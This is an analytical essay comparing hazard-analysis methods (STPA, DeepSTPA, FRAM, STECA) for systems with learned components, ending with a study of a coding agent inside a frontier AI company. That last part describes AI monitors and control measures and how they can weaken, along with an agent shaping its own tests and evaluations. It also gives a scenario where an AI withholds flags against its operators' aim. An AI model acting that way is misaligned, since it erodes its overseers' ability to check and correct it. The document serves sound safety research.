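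The filter can also count as part of the process that the network controls. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, take this view of a network that learns by trial and reward. They write the filter as a function φ(s, a) of the state s and the proposed action a. It returns a if a is safe, and a safe substitute if not. They call the environment that includes the filter "bubble-wrapped", and in it proposing a has the effect of φ(s, a). The network can therefore propose any action without causing a failure, and they prove that the policy it learns can perform as well as the best safe policy.

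In an STPA, the network would then have no UCAs for separation or airspace, and whoever builds the filter would bear the whole responsibility. However, the proof assumes that the filter is perfect and never changes, and that the system starts in a safe state. STPA is meant for cases where such assumptions fail. The Have Leash analysts describe one in which the crew turn the filter off and then on again when the aircraft are already too close. Their filter also has no information about the lead's jet wash, which can make the wingman lose control, so the network would keep some UCAs even if the filter did its job perfectly.

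The bubble-wrapped view describes training well, and it points to a scenario that the tables leave out. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a network trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it, but does not consider this a problem as long as the filter stays on. In Have Leash the crew can switch the filter off, and the first requirement on the network suggests using the filter in training. Meeting that requirement could therefore produce a network that has never had to keep its distance without the filter.

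*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a design from Amazon Robotics for warehouse robots that move among people at up to 2 metres per second. The existing safety logic sits inside the robot's navigation controller and can only stop the robot or do nothing. Negri adds a supervisor one level higher, between the human operator and the navigation controller, that can change the robot's mode, slow it down or stop it.

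Negri's analysis of the old design produced eight safety requirements, which he assigned to the perception network, the path planner, the motion controller, the safety logic and the operator. In the new design, the supervisor takes over six of them, including continuing to detect people after a sensor fails, which was the perception network's job. All nine of his UCAs are for the old design. The supervisor is a new controller and needs UCAs too, but the slides list none, and the field trials have not yet taken place.

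Negri's arrangement does not carry over to Have Leash because the interfaces differ. His supervisor sends commands to the navigation controller, but the Have Leash filter sends the network nothing and only replaces its output. A diagram with the filter controlling the network would therefore show a command link that the aircraft does not have. Drawing the filter and the network as two controllers in series, as the analysts did, seems the best choice.

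### What a neural network's process model could be

*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) lists what a controller's process model contains: the current state of the system, the ways the process can change state, and the required relationships among the variables. For the filter, an analyst can fill in all three and describe how each could be wrong. The state is the positions of the two aircraft, the possible changes are how the wingman responds to commands, and the required relationship is the inequality above.

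The network takes in position reports and outputs commands. If it is a common feed-forward network, then like the pedestrian detector it keeps nothing from one calculation to the next. The designers never gave it a variable for "distance to the lead" that could hold the wrong value.

One solution is to treat the network's latest inputs as its process model. The process model is then wrong only if the reports are wrong. If the reports were right and the network still turned towards the lead, the analyst has to attribute the turn to the control algorithm, which is the whole network.

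Another solution is to look for the process model in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Leveson and Thomas give some support for this in a footnote about PID controllers, a standard kind with three adjustable terms. They say that those terms represent beliefs about how the process behaves, and that the controller may become unsafe if the beliefs are wrong. By the same reasoning, a network's weights represent a belief, acquired in a simulator, about how the aircraft responds. If the real Learjet rolls more slowly than the simulated one, that belief is wrong. An engineer can adjust a PID controller's three terms by hand, but no single weight in a network stands for the roll rate. Unless analysts examine the network's internals, as some have tried to do, they can only find out how it represents the aircraft by testing its behavior.

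Negri attributes two different problems to a flawed process model. In one scenario, a passing robot hides a person from the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, so the input is wrong. In another, the perception network has trouble with staff in yellow vests because its training data did not match the warehouse. The first problem requires better sensor coverage, and the second requires new training data.

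The Have Leash tables have columns for the UCA, the scenario and the requirement, but none for the process model. The network's unsafe command has one scenario and the filter's has nine, perhaps partly because the network's process model is hard to fill in. The analysts, whose research was on filters, may also have spent more time on the filter.

### One kind of box for pilots and software

STPA draws the safety pilot, the network and the filter as the same kind of box. *Thoughts on STAMP*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about an online MIT workshop, calls this too simple because people work under pressure to produce and use workarounds that differ from the written procedure. A workaround may create a control loop that the designer does not know about. The writer expects Leveson to answer that a workaround that leads to a hazard is a sign that the designer missed something in the analysis.

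The same post also gives a more general reply, that the diagram shows only functions. Drawing a pilot and a program as the same kind of box means that both exercise control, but doesn't specify how each decides. The analyst considers those differences in step 4, when asking why the controller acted as it did.

This mostly works for the safety pilot. The pilot's five unsafe control actions (UCAs) look much like the filter's, but the scenarios behind them involve illness, distraction, losing sight of the lead and not knowing the limits well enough. The requirements include a preflight health check and a briefing, neither of which would be required of a computer.

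The analysis covers workarounds less well. The analysts considered that the crew might switch the filter off, but only as a cause of trouble when they switch it on again, and did not ask why the crew would do it. One possible reason is in their own list of hazards, which counts a test that ends early as a failure to carry out planned operations. If the filter keeps interrupting a test, the crew has a motive to turn it off.

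The reply is weakest for the network, because Step 4 reveals differences between controllers only if the analyst knows how each kind fails. People know roughly how a pilot gets distracted, but there is no comparable common knowledge about how a network fails when flying a rejoin.

### What came from the aircraft and what from the analysts

Several parts of the analysis follow from the planned interfaces. The network's commands reach the airframe only through the filter and the selector, the filter can replace them, and the safety pilot can override both. An analyst who left out any of these would be wrong about the system. But some interfaces were settled only during the analysis. Working on the control structure led the researchers to add six signals, including the crew's settings for the filter. They also debated whether the filter or the crew's interface should check that a new geofence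 is valid, and chose the crew's interface.

Other parts depended on the analysts' judgment. They counted lost test data as a hazard, which gave the network, the filter and the selector an extra UCA each for failing to record. They also had trouble telling hazards from scenarios. For fourteen items that came up in interviews, they decided by asking whether the item could cause something already on the hazard list.

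The clearest case is the order of the boxes in the diagram, where the lead is above the wingman because in later operations a lead pilot would command an unmanned wingman. In the test, the lead has a simple task, and the wingman's safety pilot has the final say. The person who sets the rejoin point is also on board the wingman, but the tables list a wrong rejoin point as a UCA by the lead, with a note in brackets about who really sets it. The analysts gave the lead the role it would have in a future system, which they could not have worked out from the interfaces of the test aircraft.

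They also left out the people who trained the network, which is consistent with a scope that runs from switching the network on to switching it off. But they explain the network's most dangerous command only by its training, and the resulting requirement is about how to train it, so no controller in the diagram can carry it out.

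## A reinforcement-learning emergency brake and a survey of earlier analyses

Most STPA analyses of systems with learned components, including the one of Have Leash, leave the developers out of the diagram. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 studies and found only two that modelled how the system was developed as well as how it ran. To fill this gap, they proposed DeepSTPA, which keeps the steps of STPA but uses a much more detailed diagram, and tried it on an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning.

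### What the survey counted

Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with "learning enabled systems", "robotics & autonomous systems" or "machine learning". This gave 144 papers. They dropped those that mentioned STPA only in the introduction, related work or future work, which left 59, and a closer reading left 31, published between 2015 and 2023. They then described each study from five perspectives. A count of their table gives:

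| Perspective | The 31 studies |
|---|---|
| Attribute of concern | Safety in all; also security in 5, privacy in 2 and reliability in 1 |
| Object under study | Road vehicles in 11; others include ships, drones, robots and a smart television |
| Modification of STPA | 17 change it or combine it with something else; 14 use it as it is |
| What the analysis produces | Safety requirements in all; also test cases in 4 and new system architectures in 4 |
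| Process modelled as control loops | Operation in all; development as well in 2 |

Qi and colleagues think the last row matters most for machine learning. When ordinary equipment fails in use, engineers can normally find the cause from information about its operation. A network's mistake may come from the data, its design or its training, all of which come before operation.

They also found that in every study the smallest unit in the diagram was a whole component. The analyst could say that a network gave the wrong output, but the diagram had no box for any part of the network that might have caused it.

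The Have Leash analysis is not among the 31, although it came out in 2022. This may be because the search terms did not include "neural network".

### Which roles the learned parts received

The survey has no column for this, so it cannot show how many analysts drew a learned component as a sensor, a controller or a controlled process. The following classification of three entries is not the survey's own:

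- One entry is XSTAMPP, a software tool that helps people carry out STPA. The survey gives no object under study for it, so there is no learned component to place.
- In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT help to analyse an emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. The learned part is one of the analysts, and has no role in the diagram.
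- Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, analysed an emergency brake with sensors, a controller and actuators. The controller calculates how hard to brake, which an ordinary formula can do, so the system may have no learned controller at all.

Three entries say little about the other 28, but they do show that the survey does not contain 31 analyses of trained models.

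*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which is not in the survey, applies STPA to three systems and draws three control diagrams for each. It treats a reinforcement-learning agent that sets insulin doses as a controller, but treats an image generator, along with the filters that screen its prompts and pictures, as a controlled process.

Their third system is a linear model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. It nominally supports the doctors' decisions, but Rismani and colleagues treat it as a controller if the hospital requires doctors to use it. The software's role can therefore depend on a hospital rule, which an analyst could look up but would not find by examining the model.

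### How DeepSTPA extends the diagram

DeepSTPA mainly changes step 2. It extends the control structure in two directions.

The diagram divides the model's lifecycle into data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Developers act at each stage and pass the result to the next. Reinforcement learning has no dataset to prepare, so in the first stage the developers build the simulated situations and write the reward function, the formula that scores the agent's behaviour. In training they choose the network's architecture and settings, and in evaluation they test it in simulation or on the road. Ordinary STPA starts at deployment, when the finished model goes into the car. Because the stages are linked, an analyst who finds a fault in the car can trace it back to the stage that caused it.

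Inside the box for the model, the inputs pass through the network's hidden layers to an output layer, which selects the action.

In step 3, Qi and colleagues also divide one of the four types of unsafe control action, where giving the command causes the hazard, into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" subtypes.

The extension to developers fits STPA better than the extension to hidden layers. Developers have purposes and can replace the model, so they are controllers by the tests in the *STPA Handbook*. A hidden layer passes numbers to the next layer but has no authority over it and does not supervise it. DeepSTPA can treat this as control only because Qi and colleagues count messages and data as control actions.

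### The brake that learned

The brake comes from *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017). Its network takes fifteen numbers as input rather than images. These are the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position at each of the last five time steps. Every tenth of a second, the network estimates a Q-value, the total expected future reward, for each of four actions: no braking, or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared. The brake takes the action with the highest estimate.

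The reward at each step, with the weights Chae and colleagues used, is

r = −(0.001·d² + 0.1)·decel − (0.01·v² + 100)·c

where d is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, decel is the loss of speed since the last step, v is the car's speed, and c is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages braking too early. The second penalises collisions, and a little more at higher speeds. In simulation, with 10,000 runs for each setting, the trained brake avoided every collision when it had more than 1.5 seconds before impact. Chae and colleagues attribute the collisions below that to cars going too fast to stop even with full braking.

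The DeepSTPA analysis gives five unsafe control actions as examples. The right-hand column shows where an ordinary STPA could put the same problem.

| | Unsafe control action in DeepSTPA | Place in an ordinary STPA |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Developers write an incomplete reward function | UCA by the developers, if the boundary includes them |
| UCA-2 | Developers choose wrong training settings | Same |
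| UCA-3 | The brake does not give the correct action signal | UCA by the brake |
| UCA-4 | A convolutional layer, which scans its input through a small window, has too large a window or moves it in too large steps | Cause of UCA-3, or a UCA by the developers who chose the sizes |
| UCA-5 | The estimate of the highest Q-value differs from the true one | Cause of UCA-3 |

Qi and colleagues analyse only UCA-5 further. They give four possible causes: the model generalises badly, it has trouble balancing new actions against ones that have worked, it needs too many examples, or it receives rewards too rarely. Each has a remedy, such as more varied training data or extra reward signals.

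UCA-4 cannot happen in this brake, because the network Chae and colleagues used has five fully connected hidden layers and no convolutional layer. They also already used one of the four remedies, experience replay, which means storing past experiences and training on them again. They stored 10,000 experiences, and kept another 1,000 in a "trauma memory" reserved for rare events such as collisions, because otherwise the network trained on too few of them to learn reliably. An analyst who draws a network layer by layer needs to know its design in detail, and here the analysts seem to have worked partly from a general idea of what such networks contain.

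UCA-1 is more useful, because it directs the analyst to the reward function. The function has no term for a vehicle close behind, so the agent has learned nothing about the danger of being hit from the rear. The collision penalty also varies little with speed, from about 100 points at 20 km/h to about 103 at 60 km/h. Chae and colleagues included speed so that the agent would slow down even when it could not avoid a collision, but a difference of under three points may be too small for that. The published example for UCA-1 covers only a developer neglecting secondary goals, but an analyst with the formula could have found both problems.

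### Does DeepSTPA find more?

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for systems with learned components. Their evidence is a comparison on six attributes:

| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies hazards | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Identifies causes of hazards | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Types of causal factor | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, machine-learning model |
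| Phase of the life cycle | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Complexity or difficulty | Low | High |

They filled in this table themselves, for a method they had invented. The STPA column comes from the analysis by Sun, Li and Zio, who also supplied the attributes. Different people therefore carried out the two analyses, but one of the two teams judged both, with no independent rater. The teams also analysed different brakes, since Sun, Li and Zio did not work on Chae's network. A difference between the columns could come from the method, the analysts, the system or the boundary.

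The ratings are hard to check because "comprehensively" has no number behind it and no expert list to compare it with. DeepSTPA's published case has no hazards in the *Handbook*'s sense, only three "mishaps" (damage to the car, damage to its surroundings and injury to people), which are losses. The ChatGPT study, whose four authors all worked on DeepSTPA too, notes that Sun, Li and Zio stopped after step 3. The original diagram did include some examples of causes, but an analysis that mostly stops at UCAs would be rated poorly on causes whatever method it used.

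Qi and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because DeepSTPA models more control actions and so can derive more UCAs. This is true, but it weakens the comparison. Each new control action adds four slots to step 3, so a finer diagram gives a longer list even if every new entry restates an old problem. For example, UCA-4 and UCA-5 are listed separately from UCA-3 but are explanations of it. Redrawing the pedestrian detector as a controller had the same effect.

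They also claim that the original STPA cannot identify mistakes like UCA-1 and UCA-2 without modelling the lifecycle. This is true if the diagram covers only operation, but ordinary STPA lets the analyst include the developers, as the third drawing of the pedestrian detector did. The survey shows that analysts rarely do this. DeepSTPA makes the wider boundary the default, which helps analysts who would not have thought of it.

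The ChatGPT study contains a more direct test of level of detail. The researchers drew the emergency brake and the electricity system at three levels of complexity, with 5, 19 and 30 control actions across the two systems. ChatGPT listed UCAs for each control action, and the researchers counted the correct ones. Neither the average number of correct UCAs per control action nor the proportion of listed UCAs that were correct differed significantly between the levels.

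If each control action yields about the same number of correct UCAs, the total grows with the number of control actions in the diagram, and the most detailed level would have about six times as many as the simplest. The researchers compared only numbers and proportions, so they did not measure how many of the extra UCAs described a danger already on the shorter list. Their groups were also small, and the confidence interval for the difference between the simplest and most detailed levels runs from about two fewer correct UCAs per action to nearly three more, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

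A fair test of DeepSTPA would give independent teams the same brake and the same boundary, then check whether the finer diagram led to any safety requirement that the coarser one missed. Judging by the reward function, the developers' loops might lead to such a requirement. There is much less reason to expect one from the loops between layers.

### Dividing the mission instead of the network

An analyst can add detail without modelling the network's internals. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue that a learned policy cannot be decomposed into separate control elements, which conflicts with DeepSTPA's layer-by-layer diagram. They divide the mission into phases instead. They trained a simulated delivery drone's network on the whole flight, then tested it on three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

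In step 3, Senczyszyn and colleagues treat "obstacle avoidance" as a control action and identify four UCAs: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, takes avoiding action when no obstacle is present, starts too late, or does not turn away strongly enough. The network sends no command called "obstacle avoidance", so they have grouped a stretch of behaviour under one name. A different set of phases would give different UCAs, and they list the reliance on experts to choose the phases as a limitation.

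In return, they can test each phase. The drone got past a single tree in every test without wind, in 95% of tests in wind of 4.5 metres per second, and in 55% at 9 metres per second. From the recorded flights, they attributed most failures to the fourth UCA, turning away with the wrong strength. They recommended limiting the drone to winds of up to 4.5 metres per second or training it further in stronger wind. DeepSTPA's case has no such measurements. Operators can apply the wind limit without understanding the network's layers.

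The tests left some judgments open. Senczyszyn and colleagues list coming closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did this even in still air, though it did not crash. They still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, and they propose adding a training penalty for getting too close.

### Safeguards as the controllers

Another approach treats the model as a black box and places controllers around it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University study ordinary software products that contain a model. They treat the model as an unreliable component and define a controller as anything that enforces a safety constraint, including input and output checks, monitoring, staff training and human oversight.

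Qi and colleagues complain in their survey that analysts ignore how models are developed, while Hong and colleagues complain that most studies concentrate on the model and its development and neglect the rest of the product. Both may be right about what they read, because the survey is mostly about vehicles and robots, and Hong and colleagues draw largely on work about the social harms of machine learning.

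Their example is an assistant in ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. It takes a user's request, fetches information from a trail website and writes a reply. With a language model's help, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. They then designed controllers for three hazards: the assistant does not personalise its recommendations well, it has no central place to monitor its performance, and users cannot withdraw consent or see their data.

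The existing assistant had almost no controllers to analyse, so Hong and colleagues used step 2 to design new ones. In the new control structure, data scientists watch a dashboard and can change the version of the language model or the instructions it receives. In step 3, the analysts identified UCAs for the data scientists, who may upgrade the model without proper checks or react too late to a problem. In step 4, they identified possible causes, such as too much data, poor tools, or too much trust in a new version. They also realised that nobody had to look at the dashboard regularly, so they added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a person who checks each month that the operator is still doing the job.

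DeepSTPA would probably not help an analyst find a dashboard that nobody reads or a missing way to withdraw consent, because neither involves a fault in the network. Hong and colleagues' approach also suits a company that rents its model, because the company cannot retrain the model but can add a check, change the instructions or switch versions.

This way of drawing the system also has weaknesses. The choice of controllers can affect the hazards, which STPA normally defines first. For example, one of the 50 hazards is "System lacks a centralized dashboard", and a dashboard is the controller that remedies it. Leveson and Thomas would want the hazard to be the dangerous state that a dashboard helps people notice. The definition of a controller is also very broad and includes even redundant sensors.

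The analyst chooses whether to treat a safeguard as a controller. Rismani and colleagues drew the filters around an image generator as controlled processes, because developers set the threshold at which the filters block something. With this diagram, the analyst asks who might set the threshold badly. With the filter as a controller, as in Have Leash, the analyst asks when it might block something harmless or let something dangerous through. An analyst who gives the filter both roles can ask both sets of questions.

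A more serious omission is the lack of UCAs for the model itself. Hong and colleagues list the assistant recommending trails in dangerous conditions as a hazard, but it was not among the three they pursued. Because their approach does not treat the model as a controller, step 3 does not examine how its decisions could cause this hazard. They take it as given that the model is unreliable and makes mistakes, which is sensible if the safeguards catch them.

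Other analysts would place the model differently. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists language-model agents as possible controllers, alongside people, teams and computer programs. The trail assistant is a simple example, since it turns each request into a query to the website. If "query the website" is a control action, the "not given" category covers the case where the assistant answers from memory and sends someone to a trail closed by a flood. The dashboard might show this only after a user complained.

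## A coding agent inside an AI company

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code for an engineer. It can change the systems of the company that built it, whereas the hiking assistant did little more than query a website. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed such an agent with three safety methods, including STPA. They used the same public documents throughout but gave the agent a different role in each analysis.

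### The scenario and its hazards

The scenario is set at a generic frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Its engineers use the agent on the company's own code. No company publishes a full account of its internal controls, so Carlucci and colleagues built the scenario from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, system cards, risk reports, and laws such as California's SB 53.

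Carlucci and colleagues assumed that a person normally reviews the agent's code before it joins the shared codebase, that other models monitor the agent's sessions, and that people check a small share of the cases those models flag. Some agents run in restricted environments, and staff can report worrying behaviour. They list the sources for each group of safeguards, but say that some of the safeguards are modelling assumptions and that a real company may not have all of them.

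They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. They concentrate on two of their six losses, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over infrastructure or code. The other four concern safety policies, reputation, revenue and legal standing. They leave deaths off the list because they draw the system boundary at the edge of the company and treat harm to the public as a loss at the higher level of society.

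Step 1 also gives eight hazards:

- H-1: the AI has more permissions than its task requires.
- H-2: its output enters the company's systems without effective independent checks.
- H-3: monitoring data reaches people only after automated filtering.
- H-4: safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- H-5: the AI gets a problem outside the range for which the company has validated it.
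- H-6: work proceeds faster than the oversight process can detect problems and step in.
- H-7: the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data.
- H-8: dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown.

Several of the coding agent's hazards depend on where the analyst will later put the software, unlike the hazards for the train door and the pedestrian detector. H-3, H-4 and H-7 make sense only if someone oversees the model, so the agent already has some role before anyone draws a diagram.

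### Where the agent appears

Carlucci and colleagues first define the system as a company with "internal deployment of frontier AI models as the controlled process". Their three analyses then place the agent as follows:

| Analysis | Role of the agent | What acts on the shared codebase |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Controlled process, in three settings | Human and AI reviewers, automated tests |
| STPA | Controller of the codebase; also a process that people control | The agent |
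| FRAM | One function among six | A separate function that integrates changes |

STECA, or System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, is a method related to STPA for systems that exist only as a written concept. The analyst searches a description of how the system should operate for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. Carlucci and colleagues wrote this description themselves from the public sources. Their model has fifteen controllers: six human roles, four pieces of infrastructure such as access control, and five AI components that monitor, classify or review. The coding agent appears only as something these controllers act on, whether it is doing ordinary coding, working alone for hours or sharing findings with other agents.

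Most of the five AI controllers are frontier models, so their role comes from the job and not from the kind of model, though the job does not fully determine it either. One of them blocks risky actions by the agent, which is control by every sign in the *STPA Handbook*. Another reads the agent's sessions and passes its classifications to a second model. It is more like the pedestrian detector with its list, and an analyst could reasonably call it a sensor.

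The STPA diagram has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. The main controlled process is now the codebase. The oversight team can stop an instance of the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can stop an instance, send it instructions or change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs commands.

In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst describes a system as a set of activities, called functions, rather than as a hierarchy of controllers. The analyst then asks how ordinary variation in several functions could combine to cause harm even though nothing has failed. Here the functions are the developer's work with the agent, the agent's own work, integrating changes, monitoring, supplying computing infrastructure, and setting policies.

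In FRAM, each function has up to six aspects, and one of them, "control", covers whatever regulates the function. Approvals, permissions and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) regulate the agent's function. None of the agent's outputs is the control aspect of another function, so in FRAM's terms the agent does not control anything.

These placements are mostly compatible, since one component can have both roles. But the diagrams also differ in whether they show a human reviewer between the agent and the shared codebase. The scenario has one, and so do the STECA and FRAM diagrams. The STPA diagram has no separate reviewer, because Carlucci and colleagues merged smaller mechanisms into larger control loops to keep it simple.

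As a result, the seven control actions in the STPA do not include approving or rejecting a change. Step 3 therefore does not cover an engineer approving code without checking it properly, although that would lead directly to H-2. The FRAM analysis does cover this problem. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with its code may confirm what the agent meant to do without judging the code independently. An "approve change" arrow in the STPA diagram would also have raised the problem, so finding it is not clearly a success for FRAM.

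### What the controller role adds

The published step 3 table contains 22 UCAs, of which eleven belong to the engineer, five to the oversight team and six to the agent. If Carlucci and colleagues had kept to their first definition and drawn the agent only as a controlled process, the table would not have included the agent's six UCAs.

Two hazards would then have had no UCA. H-6, about speed, is linked only to the UCAs in which the agent writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task or runs commands that go beyond the task. H-7, about influence on evaluation, is linked only to the UCA in which the agent writes harmful code. An analyst who noticed the gap might have linked H-6 to the UCA in which the oversight team stops the agent too late. H-6 seems to belong there anyway, but Carlucci and colleagues trace that UCA only to H-1, H-2 and H-4.

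Step 4 appears less sensitive to the agent's role. A language model produced about 250 loss scenarios, which the team found far too detailed for such a simple diagram. A second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types. Thirteen types trace to at least one of the agent's UCAs, but only one traces solely to them. In that type, code that is safe by itself creates a weakness when combined with what is already in the system. Judging by these traces, the other 34 types would remain without the agent's UCAs, which fits Leveson and Thomas's view that mistakes about roles seldom matter much.

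The types are so broad, however, that the same one can apply to a person or a model. "Expertise gap" covers both an engineer who does not see that the agent has gone wrong and an agent that does not write the code it should. The engineer may need a training course, while the agent may need retraining or a narrower task.

The traces are also unbalanced. Eleven types of scenario lead to the UCA in which the oversight team fails to stop a harmful instance, but only one leads to the UCA in which the agent writes harmful code. In that type, a controller comes to trust the process below it and stops checking. This explains why people might accept the code, but hardly explains why the agent would write it. The diagram omits the people who train the model, just as the analysis of the neural-network autopilot omitted its trainers.

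A 2026 essay named after Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, by someone who modelled loss of control at the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws the agent beneath a deployment and monitoring system but warns that a capable agent can act back on any level above it. This makes placing an agent more difficult still, because height in a control structure shows authority and an analyst has no obvious place for such influence.

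H-7 is about this kind of influence, which FRAM again describes better than the single UCA does. The agent's code enters the codebase, which the agent reads when it starts its next task. Over months, more of the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's judgment, including its mistakes, and reviewers use those tests and documentation to decide what looks normal.

### One hazard through STPA and FRAM

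Carlucci and colleagues analyze H-4, the mismatch between safeguards and the model, with both methods. In STPA they trace it to the UCA in which the oversight team stops an instance only after it has produced harmful output. In one scenario for this UCA, the team sees that it should act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, the warning reaches the team late. No component fails in either scenario, and the remedies would be a quicker procedure or a quicker signal.

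In FRAM, they connect H-4 with two patterns. In the gradual one, staff spend weeks and months adding exceptions to the agent's permissions and removing monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the review rules stay the same and the number of changes to review grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety, so safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together.

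The other pattern happens suddenly, when the company upgrades the model. The agent then behaves differently, but the monitoring is still set up for the old model.

The gradual pattern depends on how the analysts treat one function, the setting of policies. Carlucci and colleagues first treated it as background, which in FRAM means that it stays stable over the period under study, here a single coding task. To describe drift, they had to move it to the foreground, where it can vary. They also set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because the agent's output varies as much as a person's.

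STPA thus explains why a command comes too late once the team needs it, while FRAM explains how the safeguards and the model become mismatched. The FRAM explanation is closer to H-4, partly because FRAM looks for variation over time and partly because no controller in the STPA diagram sets the alert thresholds or the review rules. If the diagram had included a controller with the action "update safeguards", in step 3 the analyst would have considered what happens if the update came late or not at all after a new model arrived.

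Carlucci and colleagues had material for such a controller. Their STECA analysis found four kinds of restriction on the agent for which no public source names the person or team who writes the policy. FRAM would probably still have contributed something of its own, because step 3 of STPA examines commands one at a time and does not prompt an analyst to notice that several safeguards are weakening for the same reason. Neither method shows that any of this happens in a real company. FRAM calls for direct observation of how people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents.

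### An earlier analysis with the AI under control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) had applied the same theory some months earlier in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Sean Fillingham belongs to both teams. Barrett and colleagues say that AI can be both controller and controlled process, but they analyse only one arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI. They exclude automated AI controllers, layers of management and regulation, and everything before the system goes into operation.

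Barrett and colleagues offer a table of prompts for step 4 that links characteristics of AI, such as deception or rapid change, to ways control can fail. Analysts are supposed to use the table for the arrangement that matches their own system. Only one arrangement has a completed table, so an analyst who draws the AI as a controller gets no prompts made for that role.

In their worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag any that involve planning a bombing for an intelligence officer. Overseers sample both flagged and unflagged messages, and can update the AI or take it out of use. Barrett and colleagues say they chose to treat this as a system for controlling the flagging, so the AI and the officer are both inside the controlled process, and the overseers are the controllers.

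All four UCAs belong to the overseers, who may, for example, leave an inadequate AI in use or act too late to change it. A missed bomb plot is the hazard, and the AI's reasons for missing it are scenarios within the process. In one scenario, training has made the AI value privacy so highly that it withholds flags that would identify people. If the AI had been drawn as a controller with "flag" as its command, as in drawing B of the pedestrian detector, failing to flag a plot would have been a UCA.

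The session monitor in the STECA model does nearly the same job as the intelligence agency's AI, since both read text and flag what looks dangerous, but the monitor counts as a controller. The system boundary explains part of this difference. The agent that the monitor watches is inside the company, and other parts of the company can act on it. The suspects are outside the agency's system, so the system contains nothing for its AI to control.

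The same concern also appears in different steps of the two analyses. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the human controller underestimates the AI, and the safety measures suit a weaker system. Barrett and colleagues identify this in step 4 as a flaw in a process model, while Carlucci and colleagues list almost the same condition in step 1 as hazard H-4. Someone who compared only the hazard lists would wrongly conclude that Barrett and colleagues had missed it.

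### Judgment that others can audit

Carlucci and colleagues expect such differences. They write that choosing losses, drawing boundaries, deciding what counts as a controller and grouping scenarios all take interpretation, so other analysts with the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative safety methods, which they think aim to make judgments auditable rather than remove them. They therefore ask readers to treat the findings as "one defensible application of each method, not as the unique output it produces".

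Their STECA analysis meets this standard. For each element of the model, they record whether the sources state it, imply it or leave it out, and they kept the old numbering when they merged or dropped controllers. Elsewhere they report two FRAM patterns that they abandoned.

A reader can use such a record to dispute a finding. Carlucci and colleagues report that one named officer can expand deployment, by allowing temporary use of a model before a full audit, while no named person has the matching power to reduce it. But another row of their table gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" several things, including the scope of deployment. An analyst who read that row as covering pauses would have found a much smaller gap, or none. Carlucci and colleagues may have meant that the missing power is a separate one, to react quickly when confidence in a model drops.

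The STPA is less well documented. Carlucci and colleagues do not explain why they chose these seven control actions. They publish the 35 scenario types but not the 250 underlying scenarios, so nobody outside the team can check the grouping.

Even a complete record could show why the agent has two roles, but not whether a different drawing would have led to more findings. Someone has to take the agent's rows out of the table to see that H-6 and H-7 depend on the agent being a controller, and compare the STPA with the STECA model to see that the STPA lacks a question about approving code.

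Qualitative researchers have had a similar argument. In the 1980s, Guba and Lincoln proposed replacing reliability and validity with "trustworthiness", which researchers could demonstrate partly through an audit trail. Morse, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research* (2002) that rejecting the older standards shifted responsibility for rigour from the investigator, during the research, to the reader afterwards.

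Carlucci and colleagues advise developers to check each finding against their actual controls. A company that does so will find out which of the 22 UCAs do not apply to it, but it would have to repeat the analysis to identify the ones that a different diagram would have added.

Analysts normally disagree, but we also can't infer from this how much they disagree. The caveat would matter little if a second team had found the same eight hazards and nearly all the same UCAs, but if it had found half of them, what a regulator asked companies to disclose could depend on which team it hired. Some findings depend less on the analyst than others. Another team could check in an afternoon whether the published frameworks name anyone who writes the access policy, by reading the documents. But the recommendation that companies report how many exceptions they have granted to the agent's restrictions is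 based on a FRAM pattern that other analysts might not have drawn.

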